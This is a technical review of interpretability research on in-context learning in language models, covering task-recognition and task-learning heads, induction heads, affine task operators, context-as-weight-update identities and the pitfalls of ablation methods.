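Pan and colleagues define task recognition more broadly than Yang, Cho and Inoue do, including in it the application of what the model already knows about the task. Under this broader definition, a model that calls "I like this movie" positive because it learned about sentiment in training is only recognising the task. Yang, Cho and Inoue classify whatever favours the right label over the wrong ones as task learning, wherever the knowledge came from, so a head can count as a learning head without having learned anything from the prompt.

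### Two scores for a head's output

Yang, Cho and Inoue score each head by comparing its output at the last token with the labels' unembedding vectors. Let the columns of $U$ be those vectors. The matrix $P = U(U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top$ projects any vector onto the space they span. For a head with output $a$, the recognition score is the length of the projection:

$$R(a) = \lVert P a \rVert$$

The learning score measures how much of that projection favours the right label $y^*$ over the others in the label set $\mathcal{Y}$:

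$$T(a) = \frac{1}{\lVert P a \rVert} \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|-1} \sum_{y \ne y^*} a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_y)$$

Dividing the sum by the number of wrong labels gives the average lead that the head gives the right label over the wrong labels, ignoring the final normalisation. Yang, Cho and Inoue add up each head's scores over 50 prompts and rank the heads by the totals.

Suppose that hidden states have three entries, with unembedding vectors (1, 0, 0) for "positive" and (0, 1, 0) for "negative". The right answer is "positive", and two invented heads produce these outputs:

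| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | (4, 3, 1) | (0.4, −0.3, 2) |
| Projection onto the label space | (4, 3, 0) | (0.4, −0.3, 0) |
| Recognition score | 5 | 0.5 |
| Added to the "positive" logit | 4 | 0.4 |
| Lead of "positive" over "negative" | 1 | 0.7 |
| Learning score | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Head A raises the logits of both labels, which helps them outrank other words such as "good" but does little to separate the right label from the wrong one. Head B has a small effect on the label logits, but nearly all of it favours the right label. Its learning score is close to the maximum of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41).

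In this example, the recognition score is a length and the learning score depends only on an angle. The two scores can vary independently, so the small overlap that Yang, Cho and Inoue found between recognition heads and learning heads partly follows from the definitions.

The recognition score also doesn't show whether a head raises or lowers the labels, so an output of (−4, −3, 1), which lowers both, has the same recognition score as head A. An output of (0.004, −0.003, 2) has the same learning score as head B, although its effect on the logits is negligible, because the learning score doesn't reflect the size of the effect. Head A gives "positive" a larger lead than head B does, despite its much lower learning score. The scores are therefore only a guide to which heads to test.

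Direct logit attribution would rank head A first for both recognition and learning, because it adds more to the two labels together and more to the right one. Yang, Cho and Inoue found the same problem in Llama 3 8B, where ranking heads by attribution produced very similar lists for recognition and learning. A loss of task learning should leave the model guessing among the labels, but removing the supposed learning heads did not have that effect.

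### Removing recognition heads and learning heads

The main experiments covered six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters and seven classification datasets, with eight demonstrations in each prompt. Yang, Cho and Inoue removed the top 3% of heads by each score, about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B. They measured accuracy and its upper limit, the share of predictions that were any of the task's labels, right or wrong.

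In Llama 3 8B, removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, which capped accuracy at about 20%. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the label share by only about 10%. The model still mostly answered with labels but chose among them less well. Guessing among the labels would give an average accuracy of 40.48%. Yang, Cho and Inoue found a similar pattern when they removed anywhere from 1% to 10% of the heads.

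They then changed the demonstrations to disrupt one ability at a time. To disrupt task learning, they scrambled the letters of the example texts, turning "I like it" into "tkl iieI", but kept the labels. To change the set of labels, they replaced the label words with numbers. In a third test, they swapped the labels, so that favourable reviews were followed by "negative".

| Demonstrations | Without recognition heads | Without learning heads |
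|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Few answers are labels | Accuracy falls, most answers are labels |
| Scrambled texts | Accuracy still falls sharply | Little change |
| Numbers as labels | Little change | Accuracy falls, as with the usual labels |
| Swapped labels | Accuracy close to zero | Accuracy rises |

These results support the division, though some have other explanations. For example, if scrambled texts already leave a model close to guessing among the labels, removing learning heads can't make its choice much worse.

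The interpretation of the swapped-label result depends on which label counts as correct, which the description of the test doesn't specify. If the swapped label is correct, the learning heads favour the words' usual meanings, which the model learned in training. If the original label is correct, the heads were following the misleading demonstrations, and only then would they be learning from the prompt in Pan and colleagues' sense.

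The result with numbers suggests that the recognition heads don't recognise every possible set of labels, since other heads must lead the model to answer "0" or "1". Yet many recognition heads work across datasets. In the three Llama models, removing the recognition heads found on film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" also brought accuracy close to zero on two datasets whose labels include "true" and "false". The learning heads differed much more between datasets. The same recognition heads may promote many kinds of answer words while other heads copy numbers, but these tests don't establish that.

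### Choosing a label before settling on the set

Learning heads come earlier in the network than recognition heads, so choosing between the labels seems to happen before identifying them. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the top 3% of learning heads are at layer 17 on average, and the top recognition heads are at layer 26.

Yang, Cho and Inoue resolve this by treating both abilities as differences between logits. The right label can have a higher logit than the wrong one while an unrelated word has a higher logit than both, as in the two-dimensional example with "good". When they applied the unembedding vectors to hidden states at each layer, the right label scored higher than the wrong ones within a few layers, but the labels scored higher than unrelated tokens only much later. The early-layer results are weaker evidence because this method has the same problems there as the logit lens.

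Recognition heads also attend more to the labels in the demonstrations than learning heads do, while learning heads attend more to the test input. This fits their effects on the answer, because the demonstrations contain the set of labels and the choice among them depends on the test input.

### Adding the heads' outputs to other prompts

Yang, Cho and Inoue summed the average outputs of the top 3% of heads of each kind, as in a function vector, and added the sum to the hidden states of zero-shot prompts halfway through the layers. In Llama 3 8B, the vector from recognition heads raised classification accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations. The vector from learning heads helped less, but in the two Qwen models it worked as well as the recognition vector, possibly because those models already answered more than 20% of zero-shot prompts correctly.

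Yang, Cho and Inoue take the weaker effect as a sign that task learning builds on task recognition. The averaging may explain it more simply. Suppose that for a negative review, head A outputs (3, 4, 1) and head B outputs (−0.3, 0.4, 2). Averaged with their outputs for a positive review, these become

$$\bar a_A = (3.5,\ 3.5,\ 1), \qquad \bar a_B = (0.05,\ 0.05,\ 2)$$

Head A's average still makes both labels more likely. Head B's average no longer favours either, because its pushes towards "positive" and "negative" cancel. A fixed vector can supply the two labels, but the choice between them must still depend on the test input.

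In a second task, the prompt asked for a positive or negative film review of up to 30 words. A language model rated each result from 0 to 10 on whether it was a film review and had the right sentiment. In most models, the vector from learning heads led to higher ratings than the one from recognition heads. In Yi-34B, however, steered reviews scored lower than zero-shot reviews. Results were similar for book reviews with a wider range of sentiments, such as "captivating" and "anticlimactic".

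Yang, Cho and Inoue conclude that learning heads capture the link between a requested sentiment and a suitable text. But the request already includes the sentiment, and an average over positive and negative requests can't specify which sentiment to produce. Much of the gain could come simply from getting the model to write a review. In one zero-shot example, the model instead wrote a list of questions beginning "What is the purpose of this review?"

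### From head outputs to layer updates

Adding the recognition heads' outputs to a hidden state brought it closer to the space spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors. Adding the learning heads' outputs increased the right label's lead over the other labels without bringing the hidden state closer to that space. Yang, Cho and Inoue describe the learning heads' effect as a rotation within the label space. They selected the heads for having outputs that point in these directions, so part of this result follows from that choice.

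They also compared the heads with the complete layer updates in ordinary runs. At each layer, they took the three heads with the highest recognition scores and measured how close their outputs were to the label space, then did the same for the layer's change to the hidden state. They repeated the comparison for learning heads, this time measuring the correct label's lead. In both cases, the values for the heads and the complete updates correlated strongly across layers.

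A strong correlation is to be expected, because the heads' outputs are part of the updates. Let $d_H$ be the lead that the three heads give the right label at a layer, and $d_O$ the lead from all the other heads and the MLP. The whole update gives $d_H + d_O$. If $d_H$ and $d_O$ are unrelated and have standard deviations $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_O$, then

$$\mathrm{corr}(d_H,\ d_H + d_O) = \frac{\sigma_H}{\sqrt{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_O^2}}$$

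With equal standard deviations, the correlation is already 0.71, even though the three heads don't influence the rest of the layer. The correlation could also be high if many components write more strongly towards the labels in later layers, whether or not these heads cause them to.

Removing heads gives better evidence of what they do. When Yang, Cho and Inoue removed the top three recognition heads in every layer, the hidden states no longer moved gradually towards the label space. When they instead removed the top three learning heads in every layer, the right label's lead collapsed. Removing three random heads per layer had almost no effect. The selected heads are therefore necessary for the usual changes, but these experiments don't show how much of the heads' effect passes through later components.

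### Heads that change where others attend

Both scores measure only how a head's own output affects the label logits, so they can miss heads that affect the choice of label by changing later queries. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) identifies two such heads in Qwen3-4B. The prompts contain example sentences from two classes, labeled with invented names such as "foo" and "bar". Heads in the middle layers add the class of each example sentence to the hidden state of its label. At the last token, about 90 heads in the upper layers attend to the labels of examples in the same class as the test input and copy those labels.

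Gao and Gao replaced the test input with a sentence of the other class, which shifted the difference between the labels' log-probabilities by 1.33 nats. Patching in the outputs of two heads at the last token, from layers 22 and 23, produced 0.53 nats of this shift, or 40%. When they repeated the patch while holding the queries of layers 24 to 35 at their original values, it produced only 0.04 nats.

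These two heads therefore help determine the answer almost entirely by changing where later heads attend. In Yang, Cho and Inoue's terms, they contribute to task learning but could have low learning scores. The heads that copy the labels don't write most of the answer directly either. Attention heads in the last six layers directly account for 1.12 nats of the shift, compared with 0.36 for those in layers 21 to 29, where most of the copying happens.

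The two scores also don't cover MLPs. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) makes a similar division but doesn't assign the parts to heads. It links the type of task, such as matching names with foods, to the outputs of late MLPs, and particular pairs, such as Tim with basketball, to the residual stream as a whole.

### Why studies disagree about induction heads

Yang, Cho and Inoue found that removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. In both cases, few of the model's answers came from the label set. They conclude that induction heads mainly support task recognition, and describe them as a subset of recognition heads. Calling them a subset goes too far, because the top 3% of each kind must differ considerably in Llama 3 8B. The top induction heads there are at layer 17 on average, nine layers before the top recognition heads.

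Other studies reach different conclusions about how much these heads matter. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, call them a fundamental mechanism, whereas Yin and Steinhardt found that larger models could do nearly as well without them. These two studies and that of Yang and colleagues used different methods:

| | Yin and Steinhardt | Crosbie and Shutova | Yang and colleagues |
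|---|---|---|---|
| Test for induction heads | Attention on repeated random tokens | Attention on repeated random tokens | Attention from the last colon to the labels in the task prompt |
| Share of heads removed | 1–20% | 1% and 3% | 10% |
| Replacement for their outputs | Average over the task dataset | Average over unrelated text | Zero |
| Function-vector heads spared | Top 2%, in one version | No | No |
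| Right answer appears in the demonstrations | Often not | Yes | Usually |
| Accuracy after removal | Like removing random heads, if function-vector heads stay | Close to guessing on several tasks | Far below guessing |

The evidence is clearest for function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt's result for larger models depended on leaving them intact. The other two studies did not leave them intact, so some of the damage they report may come from heads of both kinds.

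The choice between zeros and averages probably matters less here, since Yin and Steinhardt's findings also held when they used zeros. It could matter more if the average came from prompts for the same task. Head A's average output over those prompts still raises both labels, so replacing its output with that average would leave task recognition intact. Crosbie and Shutova avoided this problem by averaging over unrelated sentences.

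The choice of test for induction heads also affects the result. Testing with repeated random tokens finds heads that match exact tokens. Measuring attention to the labels finds any head that reads them, including heads that match sentences by meaning or collect the possible answers. Yang, Cho and Inoue used this second test and found that task recognition failed after they removed only 3% of heads, so the larger share removed in the earlier study can't be the whole explanation.

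It also matters whether the model can copy the answer from the prompt. Sentiment prompts usually contain the right label, but in many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as naming capitals, the answer is seldom in the prompt and the model must recall it.

### What accuracy below chance means

The most extreme result is the drop in accuracy to 2.50% in Llama 2 70B. Guessing among the labels would give about 39% across the six datasets that Yang and colleagues used, so the model had probably stopped answering with labels, as in the zero-shot case. If it chose at random whenever it did give a label, only about 6% of its answers were labels. This fits a failure of task recognition, and Yang, Cho and Inoue's measurements of how often other models answered with labels support this.

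Crosbie and Shutova could not have observed this failure because they compared only the probabilities of the possible labels. A model that gave some other word the highest probability would still be marked correct if it ranked "Foo" above "Bar". The drops they found must therefore come from a worse choice between labels.

Crosbie and Shutova found that removing induction heads greatly reduced accuracy. One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. With ten demonstrations, Llama 3 8B was right 91.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 51.5% without the top 3% of induction heads, compared with 79.7% when they removed random heads from the same layers. When they kept the induction heads but blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar ones, accuracy was 58.7%, so most of the loss comes from losing this attention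 pattern. In InternLM2-20B, blocking this attention reduced accuracy more than removing the heads did.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that induction heads contribute only to task recognition. The meanings of labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" don't indicate which one is correct, so the model has to infer from the demonstrations which label goes with which pattern. Heads that match the test input with earlier examples can supply that information.

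Gao and Gao reached a similar result for label-copying heads, which they describe as "induction heads keyed on a class". Removing 20 of them lowered the right label's lead by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. When the labels were words that described the classes, these heads still affected how closely the answer followed the demonstrations, but the influence of the words' meanings came from outside the circuit.

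Induction heads may therefore matter more for choosing a label when the labels are arbitrary than when their meanings suggest the answer. To test this, researchers could use the two kinds of label in the same models, leave the function-vector heads intact, and measure both the label share and the choice between labels. None of the three studies in the table does all of this.

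## Do the examples add a fixed vector or change how each layer computes?

Demonstrations add a vector to an attention head's output and also scale down what the head would otherwise pass on, because they draw attention away from the other tokens. Researchers measured the average vector and average scaling for every head, then applied them in place of the demonstrations. This kept much of the demonstrations' benefit, even on some tasks where injecting a single vector fails. One can also rewrite the effect of any context on an MLP as a change in the MLP's weights, even if the model learns nothing from that context.

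### One head, with and without demonstrations

A head's attention weights sum to one, so any weight that goes to the demonstrations is lost to the other tokens. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, turn this into an exact formula. Let $u$ be the weighted average of value vectors that a head computes at one token, before the output matrix $W_O$. Let $e_s$ be the unnormalised weight of token $s$, which is the exponential of its attention score. If $D$ is the set of demonstration tokens and $R$ is the set of all other tokens the head can read, then

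$$u = \frac{\sum_{s \in R} e_s v_s + \sum_{s \in D} e_s v_s}{Z_R + Z_D}, \qquad Z_R = \sum_{s \in R} e_s, \quad Z_D = \sum_{s \in D} e_s$$

Now mask the demonstrations in this head and change nothing else. Softmax then divides by $Z_R$ alone, and the average becomes

$$u' = \frac{1}{Z_R}\sum_{s \in R} e_s v_s$$

The first sum in the formula for $u$ is therefore $Z_R\,u'$, which gives

$$u = w\,u' + b, \qquad w = \frac{Z_R}{Z_R + Z_D}, \qquad b = \frac{\sum_{s \in D} e_s v_s}{Z_R + Z_D}$$

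The factor $w$ is the share of attention left for the other tokens, and $b$ is what the head reads from the demonstrations. A map that multiplies by $w$ and then adds $b$ is called affine.

Suppose that two tokens of the test input have unnormalised weights of 1 each and value vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and that one demonstration token has a weight of 2 and the value vector (4, 0). Half the attention stays on the test input, so $w = 0.5$. The masked average is $u' = (1, 1)$, the demonstration contributes $b = (2, 0)$, and the head computes

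$$u = 0.5 \cdot (1, 1) + (2, 0) = (2.5,\ 0.5)$$

The demonstration shifts the average by (1.5, −0.5). For another test input with a masked average of (3, 1) and the same $w$ and $b$, the result is (3.5, 0.5), a shift of (0.5, −0.5). A fixed added vector would shift both averages by the same amount. The two masked averages differ by (2, 0) and the two results by (1, 0), so the demonstration also halves the difference between the test inputs at this head.

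Because multiplication by the output matrix is linear, the head output is $W_O u = (w W_O)\,u' + W_O b$. Xiong and colleagues describe this as a changed output matrix, $w W_O$, plus an added vector, $W_O b$. The stored matrix $W_O$ stays the same, and the factor $w$ comes from the softmax.

### What the masked average still contains

The formula is exact for one head on one input, but it doesn't isolate the full effect of the demonstrations. The masked average $u'$ comes from a run that includes the demonstrations, so it can carry information that earlier heads have moved from them to the other tokens.

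In the first layer, the hidden states are embeddings, which the demonstrations don't affect. A zero-shot run therefore produces the same $u'$ there, if we ignore the shift in token positions. Multiplying $u'$ by that prompt's own $w$ and adding its own $b$ gives the same head outputs as in the run with demonstrations. If we do this at every remaining token, the second layer receives the same hidden states as in that run. The same argument applies to each later layer, so exact values of $w$ and $b$ would reproduce the whole run.

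But getting the exact values requires running the model with the demonstrations on that test input, so the informative test is whether values from some inputs also work for others.

### Replaying the effect without demonstrations

Xiong and colleagues tested this by averaging $w$ and $b$ over 32 unlabelled inputs, each preceded by the same eight demonstrations. They call the resulting set of averages a task operator. Every head has a separate pair for each token of the template, such as "Output", one pair for all tokens of the test input, and one for all the tokens it generates. They then ran the model without demonstrations and replaced each head's average with

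$$u_{\text{replay}} = \bar w\,u_{\text{zero-shot}} + \bar b$$

The averages are fixed, so the result depends on the test input only through $u_{\text{zero-shot}}$.

The experiments covered eight tasks and four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. In Reverse, the model writes a sequence of 5 to 12 letters backwards, and in Deduplicate it drops repeated letters. In Translation, it translates from English to French, one word at a time. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

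| Model and task | Zero-shot | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, translation | 0.00 | 43.75 | 0.00 | 67.19 | 69.53 |
| Qwen3-4B, Reverse | 0.00 | 1.56 | 0.00 | 39.06 | 43.75 |
| Qwen3-4B, Deduplicate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 16.41 | 17.19 | 24.22 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 74.53 | 81.05 | 73.16 | 86.20 | 89.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 1.56 | 53.12 | 64.06 | 71.88 | 71.09 |
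| Llama 3.1 8B, Reverse | 0.00 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 51.56 | 48.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 27.60 | 26.00 | 28.20 | 25.40 | 28.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPQA | 26.26 | 25.76 | 24.75 | 22.73 | 24.24 |

The difference is clearest on Reverse, where task vectors and function vectors almost completely fail. On Deduplicate, the operator's lead over function vectors is smaller and depends on the choice of demonstrations. Over ten random choices in Qwen3-4B, the operator averaged 26.9% and function vectors averaged 16.6%, with standard deviations of 9.8 and 5.1 points. Function vectors scored 0% on translation in one model and 64% in another, so a comparison in a single model could easily be misleading.

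In the last two rows, demonstrations hardly help or hurt, and the operator doesn't help either. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that the operator copies the effect of demonstrations rather than improving accuracy in general. This evidence is weak, because GPQA has only 198 test questions and its scores have a standard error of about 3 points. Another result supports their interpretation better. When they averaged over 32 inputs instead of 8, the operator's accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 56.25% to 51.56% on Reverse and rose from 19.53% to 28.12% on Deduplicate. Both changes brought it closer to the accuracy with demonstrations, which was 48.44% on Reverse and 37.50% on Deduplicate.

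The operator doesn't exactly reproduce the effect of the demonstrations. In Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 31.25% on Reverse, compared with 21.88% with demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues also ranked combinations of layer and token by importance and kept only the top 20%. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Deduplicate from 65.6% to 82.8%, higher than the 76.6% it reached with demonstrations.

### What the operator holds

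Averaging makes sense only if $w$ and $b$ are similar across inputs. In three tasks and four models, the standard deviation of $w$ was less than a tenth of its mean for 80.7% of head-token pairs. The vectors $b$ from different inputs had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 for 92.1% of these pairs.

Some of this similarity follows from the design. The demonstrations' value vectors are the same whatever input follows, so $b$ can vary only through the attention weights. In a stricter test with two separate sets of eight demonstrations, the average similarity of $b$ was between 0.81 and 0.95, depending on the model and task. We would also need the similarity between operators for different tasks to tell how much of that comes from the task and how much from the shared template.

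On the mathematics problems, the operator may partly encode the format of the answer. The scoring program looked for the words "The answer is" and allowed at most 512 tokens, so a model could solve a problem and still get no credit. Without demonstrations, Qwen3-8B scored 58.76% on GSM8K, well below the smaller Qwen3-4B, and the larger Llama model also scored below the smaller one. The larger models are unlikely to be worse at school mathematics, which suggests that many of their errors came from format or length.

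The operator from GSM8K also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 23.60% to 51.20%, exactly as much as an operator made for MATH-500 did. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a reusable component of step-by-step reasoning. The habit of ending with "The answer is" would explain both this result and the much weaker transfer to GPQA, where the answers are letters.

### Scaling alone and adding alone

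Xiong and colleagues tested which part of the operator matters in Qwen3-4B by keeping only $w$ or only $b$. They intervened only at the template tokens and refitted the part they kept to match the heads' outputs as closely as it could on its own.

| Task | Zero-shot | Only $w$ | Only $b$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 67.19% |
| Uppercase | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
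| Reverse | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 7.81% |
| GSM8K | 74.53% | 79.83% | 34.87% | 79.61% |
| MATH-500 | 23.60% | 31.40% | 10.20% | 47.20% |

They conclude that neither part is enough alone but that the two are effective together. The results on translation and the letter tasks support this, but on GSM8K, scaling alone solved three more of the 1,319 problems than both parts together. Scaling uses only one number per head for each template token, so it copies nothing from the demonstrations. The five-point gain over zero-shot must therefore come from changing how strongly the heads affect the hidden state.

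Added vectors can carry a task, despite the zeros in the column for $b$. A function vector is also an added vector, and in the same model it reached 94.53% on Uppercase, which only requires capitalising each letter. The version with only $b$ adds a separate vector at every head in every layer, and on GSM8K it lowered accuracy to less than half the zero-shot level. This may be because each vector is an average measured in runs with demonstrations, and small mismatches build up from layer to layer.

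The operator's advantage on Reverse also comes largely from which tokens it acts on. At the template tokens alone, it scored 7.81%, not far above the task vector's 1.56%. Adding the generated tokens raised the score to only 8.59%, and adding the input letters instead raised it to 17.97%, but adding both raised it to 39.06%. Reversing a sequence requires a different letter at each step, so it makes sense that intervening only at the template tokens isn't enough. Translation requires only one word, and intervening at the template tokens alone achieved the full 67.19%.

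Task vectors act at one layer and one token, while the operator acts on every head at every layer and token. A fair test of the affine form would also add fixed vectors to every head at every layer and token on Reverse. The test with only $b$ comes close, but it applies $b$ only at the template tokens, where even the full operator performs poorly.

### When there are many demonstrations

Adding demonstrations leaves less attention for the other tokens. If each of $K$ demonstrations received as much attention as all the non-demonstration tokens together, $w$ would be $1/(K+1)$, or 0.11 with eight demonstrations and 0.015 with 64. With many demonstrations, the exact formula therefore nearly replaces the head's usual output with $b$, the vector from the demonstrations. That vector can still vary with the test input, because the test input affects which demonstrations the head attends to.

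A replay with a fixed $\bar b$ loses this variation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the operator's accuracy on Reverse and Deduplicate rose and then fell as the number of demonstrations increased. Xiong and colleagues attribute the fall to values of $w$ near zero, which may make the replay noisier. When they split the demonstrations into groups of eight and averaged the operators, accuracy on Deduplicate rose from 28.1% with eight demonstrations to 46.1% with 64.

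### Writing a context into an MLP's weights

A similar rewriting works for MLPs. A context can affect an MLP only by changing its input. Let $f$ be that input without the context and $g$ the input with it, and let $W$ be the MLP's first matrix. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, looked for a change $\Delta W$ that gives the same result without the context:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,f = W g$$

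Many matrices satisfy this equation. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(g - f)\,f^\top}{\|f\|^2}$$

Multiplying the matrix by $f$ gives $W(g - f)$, which is what was missing, because $f^\top f = \|f\|^2$. The matrix has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector. Each token gets its own matrix, so this doesn't restrict the effect of the context in the way that the rank-one limit restricts an injected task vector.

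For example, let $f = (1, 1)$ and $g = (3, 1)$, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original matrix turns $g$ into (3, 4), and the changed matrix turns $f$ into (3, 4) as well. The update therefore works for the token it came from, but it has no effect on a token whose input is (1, −1), which is at right angles to $f$.

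Attention to the context also changes the hidden state that bypasses the MLP through the residual connection, so Dherin and colleagues make a second correction by adding this change as a vector after the MLP. Their full result, like the formula for a head, has a changed matrix and an added vector.

### Why the rewriting works for any context

The derivation assumes only that $f$ isn't zero, so it doesn't matter where $g$ comes from. Innocenti and Achour (2025) make this explicit in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. They derive a version for any two MLP inputs and apply it to every token and layer of a model with layer normalisation. Dherin and colleagues point out that the result also holds for prompts without any task and for a network with untrained weights.

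Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to the MLPs in models such as Gemma and Llama in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. They tested it on Gemma 3 with a prompt that contained no demonstrations, only a request for a slightly annoyed robot's weather forecast for Mars. When they removed the prompt and recomputed the weight changes for every new token, the model produced the same words, provided the numerical precision was high enough. The method also worked when the context was an image.

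The identity also applies to a request for a weather forecast, so it can't be evidence that a model learns from demonstrations. It isn't evidence for weight changes over added vectors either. For a single token, we could get the same result without changing any weights by adding a vector equal to the layer's output with the context minus its output without it. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight updates would give the same output, and that in theory changing only the last layer would be enough. They also warn that being able to rewrite a context as a weight update doesn't mean that the transformer carries out such a learning process.

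The content of the updates is better evidence for learning. Dherin and colleagues trained a transformer on linear regression and gave it example pairs in the prompt. They compared the implied weight changes with those from fine-tuning the MLPs on the same pairs. Both reduced the error in a similar way, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. This agrees with theories that in-context learning resembles gradient descent, but the model was trained only for this kind of problem. When they replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the identity still applied, but the updates no longer stabilized as the context grew. The existence of an update is therefore weak evidence of how well a model learns.

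### One update for many inputs

As with the task operator, the rewriting becomes testable when the same change has to serve many inputs. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, averaged the added vectors over a set of examples and looked for one matrix that fits all of them as closely as possible:

$$\min_{M}\; \sum_i \big\| M f_i - W(g_i - f_i) \big\|^2$$

The solution combines many rank-one updates, so its rank can be higher than one. Algebra no longer guarantees that it works, because one matrix generally can't satisfy every example's equation.

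They applied the method to instructions rather than demonstrations in the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. With the fixed change in place of the instruction, the model translated French words into English with 92.74% accuracy, compared with 97.37% with the instruction. It named capitals with only 47.6% accuracy, compared with 79.0%. The method also stored a made-up dictionary of 32 entries, which the model recalled with 91% accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply when questions were worded differently from the examples. A fixed change to vectors and weights can replace much of what a prompt does, but how much depends on the task and on how closely new inputs resemble the old ones.

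### What MLPs contribute

None of these rewritings describes what an MLP does with the information that heads bring to it. Even a fixed vector added to an MLP's input can change how the MLP responds to the test input. For example, suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0,\ x + t - 1)$, where $x$ is between 0 and 1 and comes from the test input, and $t$ comes from the demonstrations. When $t = 0$, the neuron outputs zero for every test input, but when $t = 1$, it outputs $x$. The constant added by the heads lets the neuron pass on information that it would otherwise block. Task vectors have a similar effect on the second MLP in Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain models.

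Removing MLPs gives a rough idea of how much a model depends on them. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested eight small models on copying from a synthetic sequence. In each model, he set the output of the strongest induction head to zero, and separately the output of the MLP in the same layer. A positive figure in the table means that copying got worse. The last column gives the head's effect in standard deviations from the average effect of 24 random heads.

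| Model | Without the induction head | Without the MLP | Head compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

Removing the MLP did more damage than removing the induction head in five of the eight models. In the other three, removing the induction head did more damage, and these are also the only models where removing it was clearly worse than removing a random head. In Pythia-70M, which has the largest MLP effect, removing a random head did nearly as much damage as removing the induction head, so removing any component may badly damage this model.

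An MLP is a much larger part of a layer than one head, and other heads can take over from a missing induction head. The figures are enough to reject the assumption that copying depends on attention alone, but not enough to determine whether the MLP helps to find the right token, processes what the head has copied, or only keeps the hidden state in the range that later layers normally receive.

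## What does removing or replacing a head measure?

Removing or replacing a head measures how much the model's answer changes after later layers have responded to the change. The result depends partly on what replaces the head's output. It also depends on whether other components make up for the loss, which can make a head that contributes a lot to the answer seem unimportant.

### What takes the head's place?

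Ablation replaces a head's output $a$ with another vector $v$, and all later heads, MLPs and normalisation steps then recompute. If $Y$ is a logit or the difference between two logits, the effect is

$$E(v) = Y(a) - Y(v)$$

Zero ablation sets $v$ to zero, mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over a dataset, and resampled ablation sets it to the head's output on another prompt.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the same ablation can be mild on one prompt and extreme on another. They take two prompts with opposite answers, $x$ and $x'$, and record the activation of a single unit, such as a neuron, on each. They then express any replacement value $v$ as a "dose":

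$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(v - m)}{a(x) - a(x')}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}$$

The dose is 1 for the original activation, −1 for the activation on the opposite prompt, and 0 halfway between them. Two invented pairs show how much the dose can vary. The unit's average activation over the dataset is 2.

| Activations on the two prompts | Dose in zero ablation | Dose in mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
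| 3 and 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2.7 and 2.3 | −12.5 | −2.5 |

With activations of 3 and 1, mean ablation removes exactly the difference between the two answers. With activations of 2.7 and 2.3, it overshoots the value for the opposite answer, and zero ablation overshoots it much further. The size of the change therefore depends on the data as well as on the method the researcher chooses.

Ablation can also take the whole hidden state outside its usual range. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The scale of the final normalisation fell on 91% of these tokens with resampled ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. A smaller scale amplifies everything else in the hidden state, so zero-ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the right token's logit. They suggest either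 freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation. Resampling doesn't remove the problem, because it combines a head output from one prompt with a hidden state from another, and there may be no real input that produces that combination.

### Patching in both directions

Activation patching runs the model on a good prompt, which it answers correctly, and on a corrupted one. Copying a head's output from the corrupted run into the good run tests whether the original output is necessary for the answer. Copying the head's good output into the corrupted run tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the answer.

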